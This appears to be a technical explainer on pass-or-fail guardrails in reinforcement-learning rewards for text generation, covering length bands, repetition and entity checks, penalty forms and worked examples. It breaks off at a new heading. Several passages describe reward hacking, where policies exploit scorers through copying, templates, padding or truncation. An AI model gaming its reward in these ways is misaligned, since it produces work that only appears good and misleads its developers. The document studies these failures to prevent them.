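# Pass-or-fail guardrails in reinforcement-learning rewards for text generation

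## What is a guardrail in a reward, and what goes wrong without one?

In reinforcement learning for text generation, a language model writes texts, a program scores them, and the training code adjusts the model to make high-scoring texts more likely. The score is called the reward. No single score fully measures the quality of a summary or a plain-English rewrite, so developers usually build the reward from several automatic scores, such as one for how much of the source a text covers and another for how fluently it reads. A guardrail is a pass-or-fail check used alongside these scores. It reduces or removes the reward when a text breaks a simple rule, such as a length limit, and otherwise leaves the reward unchanged.

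Developers add guardrails because reinforcement learning often produces texts that score well but are plainly useless, such as fragments, copies of the source, or the same phrase over and over.

### The training loop

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws the next token according to those probabilities. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So for any input, the model defines a probability distribution over possible outputs, which is called the policy.

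Ordinary training needs example texts written by people, and it raises the probability of each next word in them. Researchers later judge the output by different measures. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, wanted to train directly on those measures, but the measures are not differentiable, meaning that no formula gives the change in the score for a small change in the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning can still train on them because it needs only the score of a finished text.

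In each round, the policy receives an input, such as a news paragraph to simplify, and randomly samples a group of different outputs. A scoring program assigns each output a reward. The training code then subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward to get that output's advantage. If three outputs earn 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their advantages are 0.4, 0 and −0.4. Training makes an output's words more probable in their context if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines the size of the change.

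The baseline is the number subtracted from the reward. Rennie and colleagues show that subtracting it does not change the expected update, as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled text, and that it can make individual updates much less noisy. Subtracting the baseline also means each output is judged relative to the others, so a reward of 0.5 counts in an output's favour if the others earned 0.3 but against it if they earned 0.7.

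Versions of the loop differ mainly in the baseline. In self-critical sequence training (Rennie and colleagues), the model writes one text by random draws and another by taking the most probable word at every step, and the second text's reward is the baseline for the first. In *Keep it Simple*, a text simplification system, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) found that the two texts could earn nearly equal rewards in about 30% of cases, which left little to learn from, so they switched to the mean reward of eight random outputs. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, to train a mathematics model. GRPO also compares each output's reward with the group's mean, but then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to put advantages on a common scale across inputs. The DeepSeekMath team drew 64 outputs per question. In *Learning to Reason for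 Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) call GRPO the de facto standard for training reasoning models, though their own variant draws only four outputs and leaves out the division.

GRPO also includes a KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model from which training started. The training objective subtracts this divergence multiplied by a strength, beta. *DeepSeekMath* sets beta to 0.04, while *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) sets it to 0.001, which leaves the policy far more room to move. The penalty limits the policy's movement whether or not it is an improvement, so it can slow a drift towards bad texts but also slows useful learning.

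### Why each score has a cheap solution

Apart from the KL penalty, the only feedback the training loop gets on a text is its score. A text that scores 0.9 because it is good therefore leads to the same kind of update as one that scores 0.9 because of a flaw in the scorer. The second case is usually called reward hacking, which *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, defines as exploiting unintended shortcuts to a high reward without doing the task as designed. The survey traces the problem to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

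Text generation is full of such shortcuts, because each quality of a good text is easy to maximize if the others do not count. In an early simplification system, Zhang and Lapata (2017, *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning*) used a weighted sum of simplicity, relevance and fluency as the reward, with no pass-or-fail check. Relevance was the cosine similarity between a vector for the source sentence and a vector for the output, so an exact copy of the source earned the highest possible relevance score, 1. In their news data, 73% of the words in the human simplifications come straight from the source, and a model trained on such pairs in the ordinary way already tended to repeat the source with trivial changes. The simplicity term was meant to discourage this copying.

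Coverage is the obvious quality to score in a summary, but it rises with length. *The Summary Loop* (Laban, Hsi and colleagues, 2020) measured coverage by blanking out keywords in a news article and counting how many a second model could restore using the summary. The model restored 33% of the blanks with no summary, 48% with human-written headlines of about ten words, and 73% with human-written summaries of about 46 words. Across the paper's datasets, the correlation between summary length and this raw coverage score was 0.56.

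Longer summaries do hold more information, so the measure is not wrong to score them higher. Length is also not the only factor, since the 46-word human summaries did better than the first 46 words of the same articles, which restored 65%. But the people who wrote those summaries were not trying to raise a coverage score. A policy is trained to raise it, and without a penalty for extra words, that training encourages the policy to add them.

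In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with a reward equal to the weighted share of checklist items the answer covered. Coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but the average answer became 3.8 times as long, and the share of its sentences that were both necessary and correct fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. A stronger model compared the new answers with the model's answers from before this training and preferred the new ones 3.1% of the time. On science questions, the same kind of reward did less damage. Answers became about two thirds longer, and the new ones were preferred 38.6% of the time, so the severity depends a good deal on the data.

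Scores that compare an output with a reference text can be exploited in the same way. SARI, a standard measure for text simplification, gives credit for correct additions, deletions and retained words. In *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026), outputs with surplus text often scored higher than truncated versions of the same outputs. The surplus lowered the deletion part of the score but made the output more likely to contain phrases from the reference.

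The simplicity score in *Keep it Simple* is based partly on the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which depends on words per sentence and syllables per word. A model can therefore lower the grade by putting a full stop in the middle of a sentence or by leaving out a complicated fact. Laban and colleagues retrained their simplifier with one reward term missing at a time. Without the fluency term, it wrote strings such as "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone", yet it beat the full model on most automatic measures, including SARI. Without the term for preserving content, the example they print no longer mentions Mars by name. However, the model trained without that term covered slightly more of its sources on average than the full model did (0.70 against 0.64), so the evidence that removing the term causes omissions rests more on the example and the logic of the score than on the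 averages.

A model can score high on factual precision, the share of a text's claims that are true, by writing very little. A text whose only claim is true has perfect precision, as does a text with fifty claims that are all true, but the first is much easier to write. Chen and colleagues give this as the reason training for precision tends to produce shorter and less detailed answers. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports a common failure in its experiments, in which the model reduced its errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers.

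Rewarding precision alone does not always make a model say less, however. When Chen and colleagues tried it, the average number of supported facts rose from 23.5 to 30.0, but the quality of the answers fell. A judge preferred them to the original model's only 43.5% of the time, apparently because some of the added facts had little to do with the question. Their formula probably explains part of this. To avoid division by zero, they divided the number of supported claims by the total plus one, which gives a single true claim a score of 0.5 and fifty true claims a score of 0.98, so very short answers no longer had an advantage. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran their method on a smaller budget and found that precision rose by only 1 to 3 points while the level of detail fell. A small change in the formula or the training set-up can apparently determine whether the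 policy drifts towards saying too little or too much.

*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes response length drifting in both directions within one project. Under plain GRPO, which rewarded only the outcome, the average response length shrank towards zero. Under a reward that also covered good reasoning steps but had no length penalty, response length grew out of control.

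One answer is to keep adding terms until the shortcuts block each other. This helps, and every system described here relies on it to some degree, but *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), another survey, warns that each added component also gives the policy something new to exploit. A new term can also have too little weight. Ryu and colleagues tried adding two general requirements to every checklist, that all content be necessary and that all of it be correct, and the answers were still about 3.5 times as long as the original model's. They had more success rebuilding the reward so that high coverage could not make up for low precision, which raised the win rate on the medical questions to 68%. But this requires a language model to judge every sentence of every output during training, whereas counting words takes almost no computation.

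### The definition of a guardrail

In *Keep it Simple*, guardrails are simple pattern-based scores that equal 1 when an output passes the check and 0 when it fails, or "triggers" the guardrail. Other terms in the reward, such as fluency and coverage, are continuous.

The commonest kind checks length against a band. Write x for the input, y for the output, and C for the compression ratio, the length of y divided by the length of x. With the limits that Laban and colleagues chose for simplification, the guardrail is the indicator function

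g(x, y) = 1 if 0.6 ≤ C ≤ 1.5, and g(x, y) = 0 otherwise.

The paper's passage about the Mars rover has 36 words, so a rewrite passes if it has between 22 and 54. The full model's rewrite has 33 words, a ratio of 0.92, and passes. "The rover is on Mars" has five words, a ratio of 0.14, and fails, even though it is fluent, true and very simple, and might score well on several of the continuous terms.

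The penalty for failing is a separate choice. The guardrail may multiply the whole reward by zero, as in *Keep it Simple*, or subtract a fixed amount, as in *The Summary Loop*. Either way, passing adds nothing to the reward, so the 22-word rewrite and the 54-word one get the same result from the check. The same form works for any rule that a few lines of code can test, such as a ban on repeating any three-word sequence. Chen and colleagues use it to enforce layout, giving a reward of −1 to any output that does not separate its reasoning from its answer in the required format, whatever it contains.

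Chen and colleagues use the word "guardrail" only for a different part of their reward, a bonus for answers that a judge prefers to the original model's. The bonus has two values, but it adds reward for success, whereas a guardrail in the sense used here only takes reward away.

### What a guardrail is not

Outside this literature, "guardrail" mostly refers to a safety filter on a deployed chatbot, a separate program that inspects requests or answers and blocks the harmful ones. Such a filter changes what users see without changing the model's parameters. A guardrail in a reward influences the parameters during training and is gone afterwards, so it can't block a five-word summary from the finished model. A project can involve both. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) describes a filter model trained with GRPO, using a reward for reasoning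 of a preset length. The developers then added a reward for varied wording to keep the model from gaming the first one.

A cap on tokens also differs from a guardrail. It stops generation when an output reaches the limit, even mid-sentence, but it does not lower the reward, and it does nothing about outputs that are too short. Nearly every training run has a cap, and in *DeepSeekMath* it was 1,024 tokens. A cap can also create a new fault. Laban and colleagues found that summaries that reached the word limit often broke off mid-sentence, and they needed a guardrail to discourage this.

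The graded length penalty is the closest relative of a guardrail, but it grows with the size of the violation. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a system that writes database queries, uses one from DAPO, an earlier training method. Outputs of up to 6,000 tokens receive no penalty. Beyond that, the penalty rises linearly to 0.5 at 8,000 tokens, so an output of 7,000 loses 0.25. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* sets a band around the length of a human-written response, much like a guardrail's, but the penalty outside it increases with distance and is larger for short outputs than for long ones. A pass-or-fail band treats all violations the same, so an output at a ratio of 0.59 does as badly as one at 0.05.

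The line between guardrails and graded penalties is not perfectly sharp, because graded penalties usually have a ceiling. Past 8,000 tokens, the *ReToolSQL* penalty stays at 0.5 however long the output gets, so in that region it acts like a guardrail with a fixed penalty. A study of length control in *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) compares the two forms. One of its rewards is 1 inside the permitted range and 0 everywhere else. Another is constant inside the range and falls in proportion to the deviation outside it, so a small miss scores better than a large one.

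## How did the first systems build their guardrails?

The technique was in use about a year before it had a name. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues gave a fixed low score to any text that did not end where it should. *The Summary Loop* (2020) introduced three checks under the name "guard rails", and *Keep it Simple* (2021) used two guardrails in a different kind of reward. Philippe Laban of UC Berkeley was the lead author of the 2020 and 2021 papers.

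### A fixed score for texts without an ending

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on people's preferences. They showed people four outputs for the same input and asked which was best. They used the answers to train a reward model, a second network that scores outputs by predicting which ones people would choose, and GPT-2 then learned from those scores. The tasks were summarizing news articles and Reddit posts, and continuing passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style.

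Summaries could run to 75 tokens and might stop anywhere. To make them more natural for people to compare, the program kept sampling until it found a summary with a line break between tokens 55 and 75, and cut the text there. To match this in training, a summary with no line break in that window got a score of −1, whatever its content. Book continuations, which had 24 tokens, got −1 unless a full stop appeared between tokens 16 and 24. Ziegler and colleagues call the full stop a crude approximation of the end of a sentence. They chose it because it was easy to build into the training loop.

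The rule also limits the length of summaries. Each summary is cut at the line break, so every passing summary is between 55 and 75 tokens long, and a 30-token summary fails even if it is complete.

Ziegler and colleagues had scaled the reward model so that its scores for the starting model's texts had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A failing text's score of −1 is therefore one standard deviation below the starting model's average. Because −1 replaces the text's original score rather than being subtracted from it, a text with a proper ending can still score lower than a failing one. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a sixth of the starting model's texts would score below −1. The penalty for failing grows as the policy improves. Once a typical text scores 2, a failing text scores 3 points less.

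Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, call a similar rule the "EOS trick", after the end-of-sequence token that a model produces when its text is complete. They were reproducing a later OpenAI summarizer, from 2020, and noticed that its summaries always ended with this token and stayed under 48 tokens. They suspected that OpenAI had again given a reward of −1 to any summary without the token. They used the same rule, partly because their reward model had learned to score a text only at its end token, so a text without one has no meaningful score.

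One of their examples suggests that a score of −1 for unfinished text can be mild at the start of training. A reward model gave −1.66 to a human-written summary of a Reddit post and −3.42 to a summary from a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning. Both summaries ended properly, but an unfinished one would have scored higher. After reinforcement learning, the model's summary of the same post scored 2.87, nearly four points more than an unfinished one would have.

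### The Summary Loop

Laban and colleagues set out to train a news summarizer without example summaries, so the reward had to cover everything a model would normally learn from them. They built it around a short definition of a summary as a brief, fluent text that covers the main points of a document.

The system kept its texts short with a word limit instead of a length guardrail. Separate models had limits of 10, 24 and 46 words, matching the average lengths in three collections of human-written headlines and summaries. The system also had little need for a guardrail against very short texts, since coverage rises with length. By the end of training, the model with the 10-word limit used 9.7 words on average.

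Coverage is measured with the fill-in-the-blanks test described in the previous section. The program blanks out the 15 words most characteristic of the article, meaning those that are frequent in it but rare in other articles. In the reward, coverage is the share of blanks the second model restores when it has the summary minus the share it restores without it. Subtracting the second share removes credit for blanks the model could guess from the surrounding text.

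A policy trained on coverage alone would have no reason to use punctuation, pronouns or articles, because the program never blanks them out. The fluency term supplies that reason. It takes the probability that a language model trained on news assigns to the summary and rescales it so that it usually lies between 0 and 1. The full reward is

score = 5 × coverage + fluency − 2 × p,

where p is 1 if a guard rail triggers and 0 otherwise.

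The averages that Laban and colleagues report for human-written texts show how large a penalty of 2 is. Summaries from a standard news collection have a coverage of 0.392 and a fluency of 0.612, for a score of 2.57, which a triggered guardrail would cut to 0.57. Headlines, with a coverage of 0.144 and a fluency of 0.479, score about 1.20 and would fall to −0.80. To earn back 2 points through coverage, a summary would have to restore another 40% of the blanks. That is slightly more than a typical human-written summary restores in total, so a policy could not realistically make up for a violation by packing in more keywords.

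Laban and colleagues added the guard rails after watching what the policy learned during training. Each one answers a particular fault.

The **no-repetition** guardrail triggers if any three-word sequence occurs twice in the summary. Laban and colleagues based it on the observation that such repeats are rare in common summarization datasets. Neural text generators often repeat themselves, though coverage does little to reward this because a second mention of a keyword restores no further blanks. Repetition may well help fluency, however, because language models tend to assign a phrase a higher probability once it has appeared.

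The rule is strict and can catch harmless text. One summary in the paper, about a gadget for ageing wine, uses "Oak Bottle promises" in each of its first two sentences. The sentences make different points and read acceptably, but the repeated phrase would trigger the guardrail.

The **finish-your-sentence** guardrail triggers when a summary has no end token, which means the policy ran into the word limit before it stopped by itself. Summaries that ran into the limit often broke off mid-sentence. The guardrail uses the end token as an easily checked sign that the policy finished the text, and does not check grammar.

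The EOS trick, from 2019, uses nearly the same condition but gives every failing text −1, so good and bad unfinished summaries score the same. In the Summary Loop, an unfinished summary loses 2 points and keeps the rest of its score, so the better of two unfinished summaries still gets the higher reward.

The **no-frame-filling** guardrail is meant to stop the policy from reusing one sentence template across articles. At one point the policy wrote every summary in the form "X talks with Y about the Z" and filled the slots with names and keywords from the article. The keywords restored a few blanks, so each summary earned a small positive coverage score, and the sentences were ordinary English. But the content was often wrong, since the people in the article might not have talked. Coverage and fluency scores can't detect the repeated template because they judge one summary at a time.

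The guardrail therefore keeps the last 100 summaries and counts how often each word appears at each position. If any word fills the same position in more than half of them, the penalty applies. In the example, "talks" was the second word and "about" the fifth in most summaries.

Unlike a length band, this check depends on more than the article and the summary. The same summary could pass early in training and fail a day later, after the policy has started to overuse its wording. Counting words by position also has limits. A two-word name in the first slot moves "talks" to third place, so the count works best when the slots mostly hold single words. And a policy that began most of its summaries with "The" would trigger the check even if it weren't filling in a frame.

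In the finished models, each of the three guard rails still triggered on 5% of summaries or fewer.

### Keep it Simple

A simplified text should keep the content of the original, so its proper length depends on the source. A fixed word limit like those used for summaries is therefore unsuitable, and the text can be too short as well as too long. *Keep it Simple* trained its policy to rewrite whole paragraphs from a collection of seven million news articles, without simplified versions to learn from. But for calibration, Laban and colleagues used 40,000 pairs of paragraphs from Newsela, whose editors rewrite news for different school grades.

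The reward multiplies three continuous terms and two guardrails, all of them between 0 and 1:

reward = simplicity × fluency × salience × brevity × inaccuracy.

Laban and colleagues chose a product because it reacts sharply when any one component collapses.

**Simplicity** is itself the product of two scores, one for sentence structure and one for vocabulary. The structure score is based on a target drop in Flesch-Kincaid grade level. At first the target was four grades for every paragraph, but editors in the Newsela pairs simplified difficult paragraphs more than easy ones, so the final target is 3.6 grades for a paragraph at grade 11 and 1.1 for one at grade 6. The vocabulary score compares how common the added and deleted words are, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 8 where "vigorous" is 3.54 and "strong" is 5.23. The target is an average rise of 0.4, the median in the Newsela pairs, and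 the score falls to 0 if there is no rise or if the rise reaches 0.8.

**Fluency** has two parts. The first compares the probabilities a language model assigns to the rewrite and to the original paragraph. The second comes from a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell the policy's paragraphs from authentic ones. Laban and colleagues added the discriminator because a policy can learn to exploit the weaknesses of a fixed language model, for example by altering capital letters. They retrained it after every 2,000 new examples so it could adapt to new tricks.

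*The Summary Loop* froze both of its scoring models out of concern that scorers that kept learning might coordinate with the policy and cheat. *Keep it Simple* instead uses a discriminator that keeps learning, which avoids this problem because it is trained to detect the policy's outputs. The discriminator probably also does some of what the earlier guardrails did, since a stock phrase that spreads through the policy's outputs becomes a good clue that a paragraph is machine-written. *Keep it Simple* has no separate check for repetition or frames.

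**Salience** reuses the coverage model from the Summary Loop but blanks out many more words, because a simplification should preserve nearly everything, while a summary should preserve only the main points. The program removes about 40% of the text, which is every word except very common ones such as "the" and "of". The Newsela editors' versions average 0.76 on this measure.

The brevity guardrail is the length band from the previous section, which allows compression ratios from 0.6 to 1.5. Laban and colleagues based these limits on the Newsela pairs.

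The inaccuracy guardrail is meant to catch invented facts. A named-entity recognizer, a program that finds names such as those of people, places and organizations, lists the entities in the source and in the output. The guardrail triggers if the output contains an entity that the source does not. Leaving out names from the source does not trigger it.

This guardrail rejects some good writing. Laban and colleagues give the example of replacing La Paz with Bolivia, which a careful human writer might do for readers who don't know the city. The texts from their reading experiment include another example. The original article called a library in Washington "soon-to-reopen", and a Newsela editor's simplified version said it had reopened on September 24. The new wording is more helpful, but a recognizer that counts dates as entities would flag the date. Laban and colleagues accepted such losses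 because most new names that language models introduce are mistakes.

The Mars rover paragraph from the previous section shows how the parts combine. The source has 36 words. The scores for the continuous terms below are invented, but the word counts and guardrail results follow from the rules.

| Output | Simplicity | Fluency | Salience | Product of the three | Brevity | Inaccuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
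| Full rewrite, 33 words | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.336 | 1 | 1 | 0.336 |
| Its first sentence alone, 15 words | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.288 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Full rewrite, but crediting the European Space Agency, 34 words | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.336 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The full rewrite has a ratio of 0.92 and mentions no new names, so both guardrails equal 1 and the reward is the product of the continuous terms. The first sentence on its own is simpler and more fluent but loses some salience by dropping the panorama. Without the guardrail it would still get 0.288, not far behind the full rewrite, but its ratio is 0.42, so the brevity guardrail brings the reward to 0. The text in the last row has one wrong name, which hardly changes the continuous scores because the text is as simple and fluent as the correct version and restores almost the same blanks, so only the inaccuracy guardrail separates the two.

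A clumsy rewrite with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 would earn 0.012 if it passed both checks, which is still more than either failing text earns.

Continuous terms, like guardrails, can bring this reward to 0. Suppose a rewrite changes only "vigorous" to "strong". The average rise in word frequency is then 1.69, far above the limit of 0.8, so the vocabulary score is 0, which makes the whole product 0. Unlike a guardrail, a continuous term gives partial credit before that point. A rise of 0.6 scores 0.5 and a rise of 0.7 scores 0.25, so the policy can improve gradually.

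An exact copy of the source passes both guardrails, because it has a ratio of 1 and contains no new names, so the simplicity term has to discourage copying. The more recent simplification system in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* adds a check for it. The main score is SARI, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and an output identical to the source loses 0.5 unless the reference is also identical, since some sentences are already simple enough.

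### Where such checks appear in 2025 and 2026

Developers now use similar rules for reasoning models, chatbots and document transcription. *DLER* (2025) and *SIRI* (2025) describe rewards that give a reasoning model nothing for an answer over a length limit. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a role-playing model that earns its reward only if a reply passes checks on format, length and repetition. In *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026) multiply a document-transcription model's content scores by factors for length and repetition, though most of these factors fall gradually instead of switching from 1 to 0.

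## How is a pass-or-fail check combined with continuous terms?

A check only sorts outputs into passes and failures. The developer must also decide how much reward a failing output loses, which determines whether it can score higher than a passing one.

The continuous part of the reward is s, and the result of the check is g, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In the table, a and b are two parts of s, δ and c are constants that the developer chooses, and λ is a number that the training code adjusts as training proceeds.

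| Form | Reward for a pass | Reward for a failure | Every failure ranks below every pass if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing: g × s | s | 0 | all passing outputs score above 0 |
| Fixed penalty: s − δ(1 − g) | s | s − δ | δ is larger than the range of s |
| Fixed low score | s | c | c is lower than any passing output's score |
| Zeroing one term: g × a + b | a + b | b | a, for a passing output, is always larger than the range of b |
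| Learned price: s − λ(1 − g) | s | s − λ | λ happens to be larger than the range of s |

Setting the reward to zero is the same as assigning a fixed low score c with c = 0. Both give all failing outputs the same reward, while subtracting a fixed penalty preserves the differences between them.

### How large a fixed penalty has to be

If the continuous score always lies between a minimum m and a maximum M, the best possible failing output gets M − δ and the worst possible passing output gets m. The failing output ranks lower only if M − δ < m, so the constant δ has to exceed M − m, the whole range of the continuous score.

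*The Summary Loop* (Laban et al.) subtracts 2 from a score of 5 × coverage + fluency when a summary fails a pass-or-fail check. A third of the blanks can be filled in without a summary, so coverage can reach at most about 0.67. The score can range from about 0 to about 4.3 (5 × 0.67 + 1), and the penalty is less than half of that range.

So the penalty doesn't guarantee that a summary without a violation ranks above one with a violation. A typical human-written summary would still score 0.57 after a violation. A summary without a violation would score lower, at 0.41, if it restored no extra blanks and had a fluency of 0.41, the value for the headline "Tesla shares dive after price cut, production numbers". A typical headline with a violation, however, would score −0.80 and rank below that summary.

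The same constant is therefore stricter for short summaries than for long ones. The paper prints three summaries of one article about Chile cancelling two international summits. Coverage is 0.22 for the model with a 10-word limit, 0.33 for the 24-word model and 0.39 for the 45-word model. Multiplied by 5, these scores become 1.10, 1.65 and 1.95. After a penalty of 2, the total would be positive only if fluency were above 0.90 for the shortest summary, 0.35 for the middle one and 0.05 for the longest. Human headlines have an average fluency of 0.48.

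A penalty can be smaller than the full range of the continuous score, because training compares outputs only with others for the same input. The Summary Loop compares a randomly sampled summary with the policy's most probable summary of the same article. With a penalty of 2, a summary that fails the check outscores one that passes only if its continuous score is more than 2 points higher. Two summaries from the same policy probably don't often differ by that much, which would explain why this penalty was enough to keep violations rare.

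A fixed low score c must meet a similar condition, but only the bottom of the range matters, because c must be below the lowest passing score. This is easy to arrange when the continuous score has a known minimum. A learned reward model usually has no known minimum, so no constant is certain to be low enough, including the −1 that Ziegler and colleagues used.

### Why zeroing needs a score that is never negative

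Multiplying a failing output's score by 0 lowers its reward only if the score was positive. For example, if a group contains two passing outputs with scores of −0.4 and −0.2, and one failing output whose reward the guardrail has set to 0, the mean is −0.2. The failing output then has an advantage of +0.2, so training makes it more likely. The average log-probability of a policy's words can never be above 0, so a policy scored on it would do best by failing the check every time.

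Rewards with a mean of 0 have the same problem. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model this way, so if they had used 0 instead of −1 for unfinished texts, about half of the starting model's finished texts would have scored lower than the unfinished ones.

Multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 can also favor violations when the total reward is negative. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. Their method multiplies the reward by a smaller factor the further the robot exceeds a safety limit. They point out that this also shrinks any negative terms in the reward, such as a penalty for using too much power. If a movement earns 0.2 for the task and loses 0.5 for power, the total is −0.3. A violation that halves the reward improves it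 to −0.15, and one that multiplies it by 0 removes the power penalty altogether. The violent movements that break the limits also use the most power, so they incur the largest power penalties.

One robotics reward rewrites every penalty as a bonus for good behaviour. For a quantity ψ that the robot should keep low, the reward includes exp(−ψ/μ), where μ sets the scale. This term equals 1 when ψ is 0 and falls towards 0 as ψ grows, so it never becomes negative. *Keep it Simple* (Laban et al.) also avoids negative terms, by scaling every component to between 0 and 1 before multiplying.

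Another solution is to add a constant k large enough to make every score positive, and then apply the check. A passing output with score s gets s + k, and a failing one gets 0. Subtracting k from both rewards gives s and −k and leaves the advantages unchanged, so this method is equivalent to giving every failing output a fixed low score of −k.

### A length factor with a sudden drop

The Catalan simplification system from September 2026 has a reward that is partly a guardrail and partly a graded penalty. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* gives it as

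reward = max(0, SARI/100 − copy penalty) × length factor.

The copy penalty deducts 0.5 for repeating the source. The length factor is 1 if the output is at most five words longer than the human reference. Otherwise it is exp(−4 × excess / reference length), where excess is the number of words by which the output is longer. There is no lower limit on length.

For a 20-word reference, an output of 25 words has a factor of 1. At 26 words, the excess is 6 and the factor is exp(−1.2), or 0.30, so one extra word cuts the reward by 70%. The factor then falls smoothly, to 0.14 at 30 words and 0.02 at 40. The policy can therefore increase its reward by shortening an overlong output even if it stays over the limit, which would not be possible if the guardrail set the reward to zero.

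The factor drops further for shorter references. The first forbidden word lowers it to 0.09 for a 10-word reference, but only to 0.55 for a 40-word one. This harsher drop partly offsets the fixed allowance of five words, which is generous for a short sentence.

The max in the formula prevents the length penalty from raising a negative score. Without it, a copy of the source with a SARI of 45 would score −0.05. If that copy was also more than five words longer than the reference, the length factor would move the score closer to 0, so breaking a second rule would increase the reward. With the max, the copy gets 0 regardless of its length.

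The developers added the length factor because their 7-billion-parameter model often failed to produce its end token and kept writing until it reached the maximum length. The share of outputs that triggered the length penalty fell from almost 50% at the start of training to between 0 and 5% later. Every run used the length factor, so there is no direct comparison without it. But the extra text often raised SARI, so a reward based on SARI alone would have done little to discourage it.

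### Checks that affect only part of the reward

Some rewards set one term to 0 when an output fails a check and leave the others unchanged. *Thinking-while-speaking* (2026) describes a speech model that alternates between short stretches of hidden reasoning and spoken words. Its reward is a weighted sum of terms for the balance between thinking and speaking, accuracy, and language quality. A format error, such as two thinking blocks in a row, sets the balance term to 0.

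A badly formatted response can still earn everything the other two terms offer. It loses the weight of the first term times the value that term would have had, so the check works like a penalty whose size varies with that value. If each of the three terms ran from 0 to 1 with equal weight, an accurate, well-worded response in the wrong format would get two thirds of the maximum. It would beat a correctly formatted response with a wrong answer and poor wording, which could get at most one third.

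This may be acceptable if the format is only a convenience, but it works badly when a text that fails the check is worthless, such as a five-word summary of a long article.

Other developers make one reward conditional on another. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA give the general formula, in which a reward counts only if a second reward reaches a threshold and is otherwise set to 0. They used it to train models to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens. One reward was 1 for a correct answer, and the other was 1 for staying within the limit. They compared the plain sum of the two rewards with a version that gave the length reward only for correct answers.

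| Answer | Plain sum | Length reward only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 |

Under the plain sum, a short wrong answer gets the same reward as a long correct one, and keeping an answer short is much easier than solving the problem. With both training methods in the paper, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell.

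Giving length a lower weight had little effect in GRPO runs on a 7-billion-parameter model. Lowering the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, by less than half a percentage point, even though a weight of 0.5 ranks a long correct answer, which gets 1, above a short wrong one, which gets 0.5. *GDPO* attributes this to the difference in difficulty between the two goals. GRPO's arithmetic may also contribute, because when all answers to a question are wrong, only the length reward varies, and dividing by the standard deviation gives it the same influence at any positive weight.

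Making the length reward conditional had a larger effect. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 55.4% of the AIME problems, and 85.6% of its answers were over the length limit. GRPO with the plain sum cut overlong answers to 2.1% but also lowered accuracy to 50.2%. GRPO with the conditional reward reached 53.3% accuracy, and 29.2% of answers were too long. GDPO, the paper's variant of GRPO, standardizes each reward separately before adding them. With the conditional reward, it reached 57.7% accuracy, and 12.3% of answers were too long.

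So the conditional reward improved accuracy on AIME partly by loosening the length limit. When every answer to a question is wrong, they all get 0 regardless of length, so the reward doesn't push the policy to write less. This happens more often on hard questions, which fits the results on MATH, an easier set. GRPO with the conditional reward left only 2.7% of MATH answers too long, but accuracy was slightly lower than with the plain sum (93.2% against 94.1%).

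The conditional sum is also a zeroing guardrail. If correct is 0 or 1, then correct + correct × short equals correct × (1 + short), so the correctness check multiplies the whole reward. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows the same equivalence for penalties. Let r be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let S be a length factor that equals 1 for a short answer and less for a long one. Then r × S equals r + r × (S − 1), which subtracts a length penalty of 1 − S from correct answers and nothing from wrong ones.

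The two forms differ when r can take values between 0 and 1. If r = 0.5 and S = 0.8, the product gives 0.40, which is 0.5 minus half of the 0.2 penalty. A gate with a threshold would subtract either the full 0.2 or nothing, depending on which side of the threshold 0.5 fell.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a reward by Arora and Zanette that multiplies the correctness check by a length term. A wrong answer gets 0, and a correct one gets 1 − α × f, where α sets the strength of the penalty and f rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the answer gets longer compared with other correct answers to the same question. At α = 1, a correct answer of average length gets 0.5, and one that is a standard deviation longer gets 0.27. Because f never reaches 1, even a very long correct answer gets more than a wrong one.

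### A check that limits the reward to zero

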